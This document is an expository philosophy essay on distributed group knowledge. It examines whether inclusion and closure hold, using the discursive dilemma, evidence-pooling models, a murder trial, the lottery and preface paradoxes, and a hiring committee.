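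Lorini and Rozplokhas also use costs to measure disagreement. In their example, a committee of four thinks it should fund a project if and only if the idea is innovative and the team is strong. Ann believes the idea is innovative, and Bob believes the team is strong. Cath believes the idea is not innovative, and John believes the team is not strong. Ann and Bob together believe that the committee should fund the project, and Cath and John together believe that it should not. If all weights are 1, making the committee's pooled beliefs consistent requires removing at least two pieces of information, one for each dispute.

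The table lists what the various rules yield for Alice, Charlie and Diana.

| Rule | What the group believes about Bob | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distributed belief | Everything | Consistency |
| Cautious belief | He does not love Carol | Inclusion |
| Bold belief | He loves Susan; he loves neither | Closure |
| Ranking Alice, Charlie, Diana, with level cutting | He loves Carol or Susan | Inclusion |
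| The same ranking, with level skipping | He loves Susan | Inclusion |
| Explicit belief | Just the pooled sentences | Closure |
| What all maximal consistent sets of sentences imply | Nothing, or that he does not love Carol, depending on the wording | Inclusion |

Only level skipping with Alice ranked above Charlie gives the true and complete answer here, and it works because someone supplied the right ranking.

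### Majority voting

Committees usually deal with disagreement by voting. Suppose three other friends have firm opinions about whom Bob loves. One thinks he loves Susan, one thinks he loves Carol, and one thinks he loves neither. They vote on p, "Bob does not love Carol", on q, "Bob loves Susan", and on whether p implies q.

| Friend's opinion | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loves Susan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
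| He loves neither | Yes | No | No |
| He loves Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each friend is consistent, but one majority accepts p, another accepts p → q, and a third rejects q. Closure therefore fails, and if rejecting q means accepting "not q", the group is also inconsistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this conflict the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, another majority that the defendant's conduct would breach it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

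The problem is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider all procedures that turn individual judgments into group judgments and meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for every combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on who accepts it.

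They prove that no such procedure always yields group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed. Their proof concerns p, q and "p and q", but the table above illustrates the argument with three people and a conditional. The propositions p, p → q and "not q" have two supporters each, so the procedure must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three would be inconsistent. If the procedure accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the negation of p → q. That negation entails p, so closure requires the procedure to accept p after all.

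According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List later proved a similar theorem that covers the conditional directly. If the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and the group adopts whatever its members unanimously accept, then only a procedure that copies one fixed member always gives complete and consistent results.

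Groups can avoid the problem by relaxing one of the requirements. Majority voting works if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. It works because the majority in an odd-numbered group then always agrees with the person in the middle. A group can also let one person decide, take no position on questions without a large enough majority, or vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. With the last method, the three friends would accept as a group that Bob loves Susan, although two of them reject it.

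Voting on the premises can even commit a group to something that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise would pass by two votes to one.

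This differs from distributed knowledge, because if a group has the information that q, then q is true and no member can know "not q". The friends' votes are not all true, and a majority can vote for a false sentence. The dilemma therefore shows that majority opinion is not closed, but it gives no reason to deny closure for combined knowledge. It needs only two premises, so it does not depend on small risks of error adding up over many.

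### Pooling evidence instead of beliefs

A group can also avoid conflict by pooling the evidence behind its members' beliefs. In *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), agents believe that things are still as they last saw them, and the group's distributed belief comes from combining their observations. If one agent saw a lamp on at noon and another saw it off at one o'clock, their current beliefs conflict, but their observations are compatible, and the pair believes that the lamp is off. The first agent's belief does not become the group's, so inclusion fails for belief even though the group has everything that either agent saw.

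These observations are always correct, but evidence is often false, and a group that pools false evidence may fail to know something that one of its members knew. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) study this in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, using models with two kinds of evidence. An agent's hard evidence is its cell in a partition, as in S5, and is always true. A piece of soft evidence is a non-empty set of worlds within that cell. This set need not contain the actual world, so soft evidence can be false, and two pieces can contradict each other.

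Agents can combine their evidence. If two pieces have worlds in common, the set of these worlds is also evidence. So is any union of pieces, which says that at least one of them is true. Together with the empty set, the resulting sets form what mathematicians call a topology, hence the name "topological evidence models". Baltag and colleagues define belief and knowledge as follows:

- A justification for φ is a piece of evidence that entails φ and is compatible with every piece of evidence the agent has.
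- An agent believes φ if it has a justification for φ.
- An agent knows φ if it has a justification for φ that is true in the actual world.

Knowledge of this kind is factive, since true evidence entails only truths. But it is fallible, because new evidence may contradict the justification and so defeat it. For a group, Baltag and colleagues pool all the members' hard and soft evidence, combine it in the same way, and apply the same definitions.

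### A murder trial

In their example, a man is on trial for murdering his wife. He is guilty if he killed her or intended to, and in fact he did both. The jury foreperson has heard, correctly, that he asked about life insurance payments shortly before her death, which suggests intent. She has also heard a friend give him a false alibi. The detective has a statement from a drunk witness who correctly identified the husband as the killer, and love letters, forged by the husband, that suggest he meant his wife no harm. The court has ruled the detective's evidence inadmissible, so the foreperson has not seen it, and the detective has not heard hers.

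| World | Did he kill her? | Did he intend to? | Is he guilty? | Evidence that is true there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | No | Yes | Witness, letters |
| w2 (actual) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Insurance, witness |
| w3 | No | No | No | Alibi, letters |
| w4 | No | Yes | Yes | Insurance, alibi |

The foreperson knows that the husband is guilty. The insurance evidence entails his guilt, is true in w2, and is compatible with the alibi, since both are true in w4. Her evidence also leads her to believe, wrongly, that he did not carry out the killing, but he would be guilty even if that were true. The detective also knows that he is guilty, because the witness's statement is true and compatible with the letters.

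Now suppose they share all their evidence. The letters contradict the insurance evidence, and the alibi contradicts the witness. Together, the alibi and the letters point to w3, where the husband is innocent. There is now a combination of evidence for each of the four worlds. A justification has to be compatible with all of these combinations, so it cannot exclude any world. The pair no longer even believes the husband is guilty, although each of them knew it before sharing.

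This is an extreme failure of inclusion for knowledge, because the group doesn't know something that every member knows. Both members know the same true thing, so their knowledge doesn't conflict. But when they pool their information, false evidence comes with it and defeats that knowledge.

Closure still holds. If two justifications are compatible with all the evidence, so is their combination, and if both are true, their combination is true. The argument from K_1 φ and K_2(φ → ψ) to the group's knowledge of ψ therefore fails at the inclusion step. Let φ be "he intended to kill her" and ψ be "he is guilty". The foreperson knows φ. The detective knows that φ implies ψ, because this holds in all four worlds. But after they pool their evidence, the pair knows neither φ nor ψ.

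### What remains of inclusion

Baltag and colleagues replace inclusion with three weaker laws for the group A of all agents. K_A φ means that this group knows φ, and B_A φ means that it believes φ.

| Law | Form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Super-introspection | B_i φ → K_A B_i φ | The group knows what its members believe |
| Weak monotonicity | (K_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ | If a member knows φ and the group believes φ, the group knows φ |
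| Consistency with distributed knowledge | If each member i knows φ_i, then A does not believe that the conjunction of all the φ_i is false | The group never believes the opposite of what its members' knowledge jointly implies |

Weak monotonicity holds because the member's true evidence for φ also belongs to the group. If the group has a justification for φ as well, the union of the two is a justification that is true in the actual world. The last law holds because the members' true justifications have at least the actual world in common, so their combination is part of the group's evidence, and every justification the group has must be compatible with it. In the trial, the pair can lose its knowledge that the husband is guilty, but it can't come to believe that he is innocent.

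Together with the usual principles for knowledge and belief, these laws give a complete and decidable system for individuals and the group of all agents. The completeness proof again starts from pseudomodels but needs an additional step to represent their knowledge and belief in terms of evidence. The laws also hold for smaller groups, but nobody has shown that they are complete when the language covers all subgroups, a problem Baltag and colleagues leave open.

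Earlier writers objected to this way of pooling because inclusion fails. Saúl Fernández González proposed combining only the members' justifications, which restores inclusion. In the trial, the foreperson knows that the husband intended to kill his wife, and the detective knows that he did kill her, so on this definition they have distributed knowledge of both.

Baltag and colleagues reply that the members could not reach this result by communicating. With fallible knowledge, people cannot tell which of their beliefs are knowledge. The foreperson is as convinced by the false alibi as by the true insurance evidence, so she can't pick out what she knows and share only that. The best she and the detective can do is share all their evidence. Each of them then knows exactly the facts about the case that the pair already knew as a group under Baltag and colleagues' definition.

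This is a good argument if group knowledge means what the members could come to know by sharing. It is weaker against Halpern and Moses's informal definition in terms of a wise man, because one can describe what follows from the members' knowledge without assuming that they can tell it apart from their mistakes. Fernández's definition does this, but from the point of view of somebody who already knows which evidence is true.

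Defenders of inclusion can also point out that it still holds for the evidence itself. If a member has hard evidence for φ, or a true piece of soft evidence for φ, so does every group the member belongs to. A group has evidence of either kind for exactly the propositions that follow from those its members have such evidence for. Baltag and colleagues give a complete and decidable system for group evidence, in which monotonicity holds for all groups. For hard evidence, the group's operator is distributed knowledge in the original sense.

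Inclusion therefore holds as long as "information" means what an agent's situation rules out with certainty, as it did for the processors and the card players. It can fail for fallible knowledge, which is most of what people ordinarily claim to know. In the trial, neither the foreperson nor the detective has hard evidence that rules out any of the four worlds, so inclusion guarantees the pair only the certainty that one of the four is actual.

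## Objections to closure

In the murder trial, the pair did not know what each of its members knew, so the argument for closure failed at the inclusion step. Critics of closure itself object to the other step. They can accept that a group knows whatever its members know and still deny that it knows everything that follows from that.

### A code that nobody can compute

Suppose Alice has a card with a number on it, and Charlie knows that the code for a safe is the smallest prime factor of that number. If the number is 91, they can open the safe as soon as they talk, because 91 is 7 times 13 and the code is therefore 7. Now suppose the number is the product of two primes so large that nobody can find them, even with a computer. Alice's information rules out every world in which the card has a different number, and Charlie's rules out every world in which the code isn't the smallest prime factor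 of the number on the card. A number has the same factors in every world, so the code is the same in every world that both consider possible. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of the code, although neither could ever work it out.

This difficulty is not specific to groups. If Charlie looked at Alice's card, he alone would know the code in the same sense, and he still couldn't open the safe. Let f be the smallest prime factor of N, let φ be "the number on the card is N" and let ψ be "the code is f". Alice knows φ. Charlie knows that φ implies ψ on the possible-worlds definition, because the implication holds in every world he considers possible. The pair then needs only one simple step to reach ψ. But working out the implication requires the hard calculation of finding f, so anyone who thinks that people know only what they can work out should deny that Charlie knows it. On that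 view, the case isn't a counterexample to the argument for closure, because one of the argument's assumptions is false.

Halpern and Moses point out that their definition ignores a processor's computing power. They write that if knowledge is supposed to correspond closely to what processors can do, it is often crucial that its definition depend on that power. They do not offer such a definition for groups or say which restrictions it would have to satisfy.

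They also explain that the idealised definition, which ignores computing power, is useful for proving that a task is impossible. If processors cannot perform a task even with all the knowledge that their complete histories give them, they cannot perform it at all. For Alice and Charlie, the definition correctly implies that they lack computing power rather than information.

Closure is less suitable for predicting what people will do. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) accepts it as a fair assumption for agents with strong reasoning ability, but not for typical people, who know far less than the usual model implies. A designer who assumed operators know everything that follows from their displays would expect too much of them.

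### Collective awareness

Fagin and Halpern's notion of explicit knowledge, which requires awareness as well as implicit knowledge, is one way to represent limited reasoning. *Distributed Explicit Knowledge and Collective Awareness* (Burrieza and Fernández-Fernández, 2015) extends this notion to groups. A group has explicit distributed knowledge of φ if it has distributed knowledge of φ in the usual sense and is collectively aware of φ.

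They place two conditions on collective awareness. A group must be aware of every sentence that all its members are aware of, and it can be aware of a sentence about basic facts only if at least one member is aware of it. For example, if nobody in a group has heard of the trigeminus, the group cannot be aware that the trigeminus is a nerve.

Within these limits, a group's awareness depends on how its members communicate. Suppose agent 1 explicitly knows p, and agent 2 explicitly knows p → q. The pair has distributed knowledge of q in the usual sense, but may or may not have explicit distributed knowledge of q.

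| What the agents do | What the pair is aware of | Does it explicitly have q? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not communicate | Nothing | No |
| Agent 1 shares only r, and agent 2 says nothing | r | No |
| They share everything and draw the conclusion | p, r, p → q, q | Yes |
| They share p and p → q but do not draw the conclusion | p, p → q | No |

In the last row, the pair explicitly knows both premises but not the conclusion, so closure fails. Burrieza and Fernández-Fernández suggest that the agents may lack modus ponens, the rule that leads from these premises to q. Inclusion fails in the first two rows, where agent 1 explicitly knows p but the pair does not.

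One can restore the original argument by requiring the group to be aware of everything that follows from what its members explicitly know. Then, if agent 1 explicitly knows φ and agent 2 explicitly knows φ → ψ, the group explicitly knows ψ. But this requirement removes the limits on the group's reasoning that awareness was introduced to represent.

Explicit distributed knowledge is a better guide than D_G to what the members will say or do next, but it is still defined in terms of D_G and awareness. The awareness condition restricts what follows from the members' combined information, so one first needs an account of what follows from it.

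### One premise or many

Philosophers often distinguish closure under a single premise from closure under several. Someone who knows both φ and χ may know everything that each entails on its own, but not know something that follows only from the two together. The usual logic of a single agent cannot represent this case, because K_i satisfies both kinds of closure. Allo (2011), in *The Many Faces of Closure and Introspection*, uses group knowledge to distinguish the two kinds.

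"Someone knows" fails closure only when there are several premises. It is closed under single ones, because anyone who knows φ also knows whatever φ entails. In Allo's definitions, it differs from distributed knowledge only in the order of "some member" and "every world":

- Someone in the group knows φ if some member can exclude every world where φ is false.
- The group has distributed knowledge of φ if every world where φ is false is one that some member can exclude.

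Allo then treats a single person as a group of components, which one can think of as different frames of mind. Each component reasons perfectly. A person implicitly knows whatever is distributed knowledge among the components, and explicitly knows whatever at least one component knows. If all the components know something, the person also has ready access to it. Allo draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who thought that when we make a deduction, we learn nothing from outside and only put together information that, in a sense, we already had. What looks to an observer like reasoning is then communication between the components.

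On this picture, closure can mean that a person already has the conclusion explicitly, or only that the person could reach it without new information from outside. Explicit knowledge does not satisfy the first, stronger version, but there is a partial substitute. If every component knows all the premises but one, and some component also knows the remaining premise, that component knows all of them and therefore knows the conclusion. If two premises are each known to only one component, the components may have to communicate before any of them knows the conclusion.

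Even the weaker version has exceptions, as the Moore sentence about Bob and Susan showed. Allo gives a similar sentence for groups: "we have distributed knowledge of p, and none of us knows p". A group can have distributed knowledge of this, but no member can know it.

This account convincingly describes people who know two things and have never connected them. But it does not help with the code for the safe, because Allo's components are perfect reasoners, and any component that had both N and Charlie's rule would know the code at once.

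### Agents who overlook their own ignorance

Limited reasoning can also make the intersection definition credit a group with too little knowledge. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2023) shows this with two possible states of the world and two people, Carol and Bob. Carol never knows which state is actual. Bob knows in state 1 but not in state 2.

| Actual state | Carol considers possible | Bob considers possible | Both consider possible | Possible after they talk |
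|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |

In state 2, Bob could reason that if state 1 were actual, he would know it, and that since he doesn't know it, the actual state must be 2. He doesn't draw this inference because he lacks negative introspection and so does not notice his own ignorance. Carol does have negative introspection, so if Bob shares everything he knows with her, she can draw the inference and tell him the result. Crescenzi concludes that they have distributed knowledge of the actual state, even though the intersection leaves both states open.

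Crescenzi models agents' inferences to determine what such groups can find out. All agents can draw logical conclusions, and some can also reflect on what they know or on what they do not know. The order of these steps may matter, so two equally introspective agents can reach different conclusions from the same information. Crescenzi distinguishes seven types of reasoner, and in some pairs of types, each can make inferences that the other cannot.

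In some groups, one member can make every inference that any other member can make. Once the others tell this member what they know, he or she becomes the wise man of the traditional definition. In the remaining groups, this role requires two members. Everyone shares what they know with these two, who draw conclusions and then share them with each other. Such a group may learn more than any one member could have inferred from everyone's initial knowledge.

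None of this counts against closure, since even agents with no introspection make every logical deduction in Crescenzi's model. The example instead calls into question whether the intersection is an upper limit on what a group can find out.

Halpern and Moses can avoid this problem because they start from views. On their account, what Bob knows depends only on his view. Since he knows different things in the two states, his views must differ too, and a wise man with access to his view could tell the states apart whether or not Bob notices anything. The case of Carol and Bob is therefore a counterexample only if one takes the relations between worlds as given and lets them reflect Bob's mistakes in reasoning.

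### Premises that are only probable

So far we have assumed that the premises are certain. Suppose instead that knowing something requires only that it is true and has a probability of at least 0.9 on one's evidence. Alice has a report that the bridge is open, and Charlie has a report that the ferry is running. Each report has a 0.93 probability of being correct, and both are correct. The reports are independent, so these probabilities stay the same when Alice and Charlie pool their evidence. The pair therefore knows that the bridge is open and knows that the ferry is running. But the probability that both are true is 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, which is below 0.9, so the pair does not know that both are true.

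In the closure principle, let φ be "the bridge is open" and ψ be "the bridge is open and the ferry is running". The implication φ → ψ is false only if the bridge is open and the ferry isn't running, which has a probability of 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651.

| Sentence | Probability on the pooled evidence | Does the pair know it? |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.93 | Yes |
| φ → ψ | 0.9349 | Yes |
| ψ | 0.8649 | No |

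Closure under a single premise causes no such trouble. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true whenever φ is, so it is at least as probable. With several premises, the risk that the conclusion is false can be as large as the sum of the premises' risks. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the conjunction of two has a probability of at least 0.9, but the conjunction of three can be as low as 0.85. No standard short of certainty is enough for groups of every size. If ten members each contribute an independent premise with a probability of 0.93, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.48.

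The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, illustrates the problem. Suppose that exactly one of twenty tickets will win, and each has a 0.95 probability of losing. If that is enough for believing that a ticket will lose, we should believe it of every ticket. By closure, we should then believe that no ticket will win, even though we know that one will.

The result for knowledge is just as strange when twenty people hold one ticket each. Each of the nineteen losers correctly believes, with a probability of 0.95, that their own ticket will lose, so by the standard of 0.9 they know it. Inclusion and closure then imply that the nineteen have distributed knowledge, before the draw, that the twentieth ticket will win, even though the probability of this on all their evidence is 0.05.

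In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. A group version involves an encyclopaedia with a hundred contributors, who each write one entry with a 0.99 probability of being correct. If the entries are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is about 0.37. Suppose they all are. Each contributor then knows that their own entry is correct, and closure implies that the group knows the encyclopaedia contains no mistakes, even though an editor could reasonably warn readers to expect some.

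These examples show that closure under several premises is incompatible with a standard of high probability. They do not affect D_G, which describes what the members' information rules out. If Alice's report may be wrong, she considers possible some world where the bridge is closed, however improbable, and so K_i does not apply. No ticket holder can rule out the world where their own ticket wins, so the nineteen losers have no distributed knowledge of the winner. If Alice can rule out every world where the bridge is closed, and Charlie can rule out every world where the ferry isn't running, then no world remains in which either is the case, and there is no risk to add up.

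A problem with this reply is that K_i would apply to hardly anything people say they know if it required us to rule out every conceivable error. Fallibilists, whose view Boddy (2014) explains in *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge*, hold that we know many ordinary things without being able to rule out every possibility of error.

In practice, modellers leave out worlds that seem too far-fetched to matter. An engineer, for example, might leave out those in which a sensor is broken. Closure then holds within the model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose we are 93 per cent sure that Alice's report rules out a closed bridge, and independently 93 per cent sure that Charlie's rules out a cancelled ferry. We should then be only about 86 per cent sure that the pair has distributed knowledge that the bridge is open and the ferry is running. Closure still holds, because the pair has distributed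 knowledge of the conclusion whenever it has distributed knowledge of the premises. But we should be less confident in a conclusion that depends on many people's information than in any one of their contributions.

Some philosophers reject even closure under a single premise. As Allo recounts, Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick thought this was the best way to answer the sceptic. It allows us to say that we know we have hands but don't know that we aren't handless brains in vats. The proof of closure relied on one fixed set of worlds for all sentences, whereas on Dretske and Nozick's view the possibilities a person must rule out have to depend on what the person is said to know. Their reasons concern individual knowledge, and combining several people's information adds nothing to them.

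### When nobody has put the pieces together

Another objection is that a conclusion nobody has drawn is not yet knowledge, however certain its premises are. Williams made the same point in remarking that somebody must know whatever is known, and Hilpinen's notion of impersonal knowledge was one way to resist it. Philosophers still disagree about such cases.

Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, describes a troop of scouts checking a cycle path for litter. Each scout searches one section, and none finds anything. Before they report back, no scout knows that the whole path is clean, but Habgood-Coote thinks the scouts as a group already know it. The conclusion depends on a premise about each section, and each scout has only one of these premises.

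In another of his examples, from the philosopher Alexander Bird, NASA divides the work of building a space shuttle among specialists who know nothing about one another's tasks. Jenkins and colleagues (2014) presented 116 people with a case like this. According to Habgood-Coote's analysis of their data, people gave an average rating of 6.48 out of 7 to the claim that the group knew how to do the job, 3.10 to the claim that some member knew, and 1.68 to the claim that every member did. Ordinary speakers evidently do not think that a group knows only what one of its members knows. However, NASA's specialists are working together on a plan, so the result may not apply to people who have never heard of one another.

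Jennifer Lackey has argued that we sometimes say a group knows something when it is merely in a position to know it. On this view, the scouts do not know that the path is clean until they compare notes. Lackey's account of justified group belief, as Habgood-Coote reports it, requires a significant number of the relevant members to hold the belief. Before the scouts report, none of them has a justified belief about the whole path. Habgood-Coote replies that the group's knowledge already explains and justifies its actions. If the council offered a reward for a clean path, the troop could properly claim it on the basis of what its members know.

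Other accounts require more than true information held by the right members. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) uses Bird's names for two of the main approaches, the "commitment model" and the "distributed model". Raimo Tuomela is among the defenders of the commitment model, and his *Group Knowledge Analyzed* (2004) is mainly about knowledge that is normatively binding on a social group. Such knowledge needs more than social justification when it concerns natural facts, but its justification is purely social when it concerns the group's own institutions, such as who counts as a member of a club. Alice and Charlie have made no commitment about whom Bob loves, so their combined information is not knowledge of this kind.

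Bird defends the distributed model, but the model's name is misleading here. As Habgood-Coote explains, Bird expects group knowledge to come from a social process that produces propositions, to pass through a mechanism that filters out falsehoods, and to be available for social action. The information about Bob meets none of these conditions. Habgood-Coote thinks Bird asks for too much, since NASA could have hired people who had taught themselves everything they needed, with no social process producing their knowledge. He keeps only a version of the last condition. On his account, a group knows the answer to a question if its members know partial answers that combine into a complete one, and this complete answer is available to the group when it acts.

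He also applies this to the FBI before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Samuel Berger, a former national security adviser, told the official inquiry that "the F.B.I didn't know what it did know". Habgood-Coote takes this to mean that the bureau had collective knowledge about the attackers but could not act on it because it did not know it had that knowledge. This reading fits badly with his own account, unless "available" only means that the FBI could have used the information if its procedures had been better.

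A different approach starts from the reasons a group accepts. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a jury that justifiedly believes a defendant is innocent although no juror justifiedly believes it. Many philosophers explain such cases by saying that something is a group's reason only if the members jointly accept it as one, or would. If the same condition applies to what a group knows, the argument for closure fails one step earlier than its critics suggest. Inclusion fails before we come to any consequences, because what Charlie knows privately does not belong to the group until both members have accepted it.

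### Counting only shared questions

Any set of people has distributed knowledge. Boddy gives the example of everybody who happens to be in New York City, and notes that most philosophers would not regard them as a group that can know anything. Some philosophers require such a group to have institutions for adopting judgments, while others require a common goal with an agreed division of labour, or a joint commitment to certain assumptions. Boddy proposes that the members must take an interest in one another's knowledge and questions, and defines collective knowledge as distributed knowledge about a question they share.

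In *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, Baltag, Boddy and Smets develop this idea with the example of a hiring committee. Alan, a philosopher, and Betty, a logician, have to choose between John and Mary. Each candidate has a score from 0 to 10 in three areas, and the one with the higher total is better.

| | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
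| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| Who knows the scores? | Both | Alan | Betty | Neither |

Alan and Betty have distributed knowledge that Mary is the better candidate. But suppose Alan considers logic irrelevant to the job, and Betty considers philosophy irrelevant. If they tell each other everything, each will disregard information needed to conclude that Mary is better. They can then agree only on the references, which they both knew from the start, and John may get the job.

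Baltag and colleagues represent an agent's questions by a partition of the worlds, where two worlds are in the same cell if all the agent's questions have the same answers in both. They assume agents can learn only what bears on their own questions. After everybody has shared everything, an agent considers a world possible if the agent's questions have the same answers there as in some world that nobody could rule out before. Alan therefore still considers every combination of logic scores possible. The group's potential knowledge is whatever would be common knowledge among its members after this sharing. It includes everything that was common knowledge before, and everything in it was already distributed knowledge.

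Potential knowledge satisfies closure, because it too means truth in every world of a certain set, but it does not satisfy inclusion. Let φ be "the philosophy scores are 10 for John and 8 for Mary" and ψ be "Mary has the higher total". Alan knows φ. Betty knows the other scores, so she knows that φ implies ψ. But because Betty will not accept φ, the committee has neither φ nor ψ as potential knowledge.

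The assumption that people learn nothing outside their own questions is very strong. Baltag and colleagues intend it for what they call normal situations, in which nobody's questions change. One of their examples is the fit between the coasts on either side of the Atlantic. Geographers had noticed it for centuries, but it answered no question that scientists took seriously. In 1912 Alfred Wegener used it as evidence that the continents had drifted apart, but most scientists long continued to regard it as a coincidence. On this account, those scientists did not really know that the coasts fit together, although they could see it on any map. It seems more natural to say that they knew it but failed to see why it mattered.

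Baltag and colleagues reject distributed knowledge as a measure of what a group can achieve, because it gives only an upper limit. Its defenders can accept this. D_G represents what the members' information settles, and on that reading Lackey's description of the scouts as in a position to know is close to what D_G was meant to express. It does not imply that the members have drawn the conclusion, that they care about it or that anyone may hold them to it. The upper limit is still useful to the hiring committee, because it shows that Alan and Betty's scores are enough to decide between the candidates and that they would gain nothing from more references or another interview.
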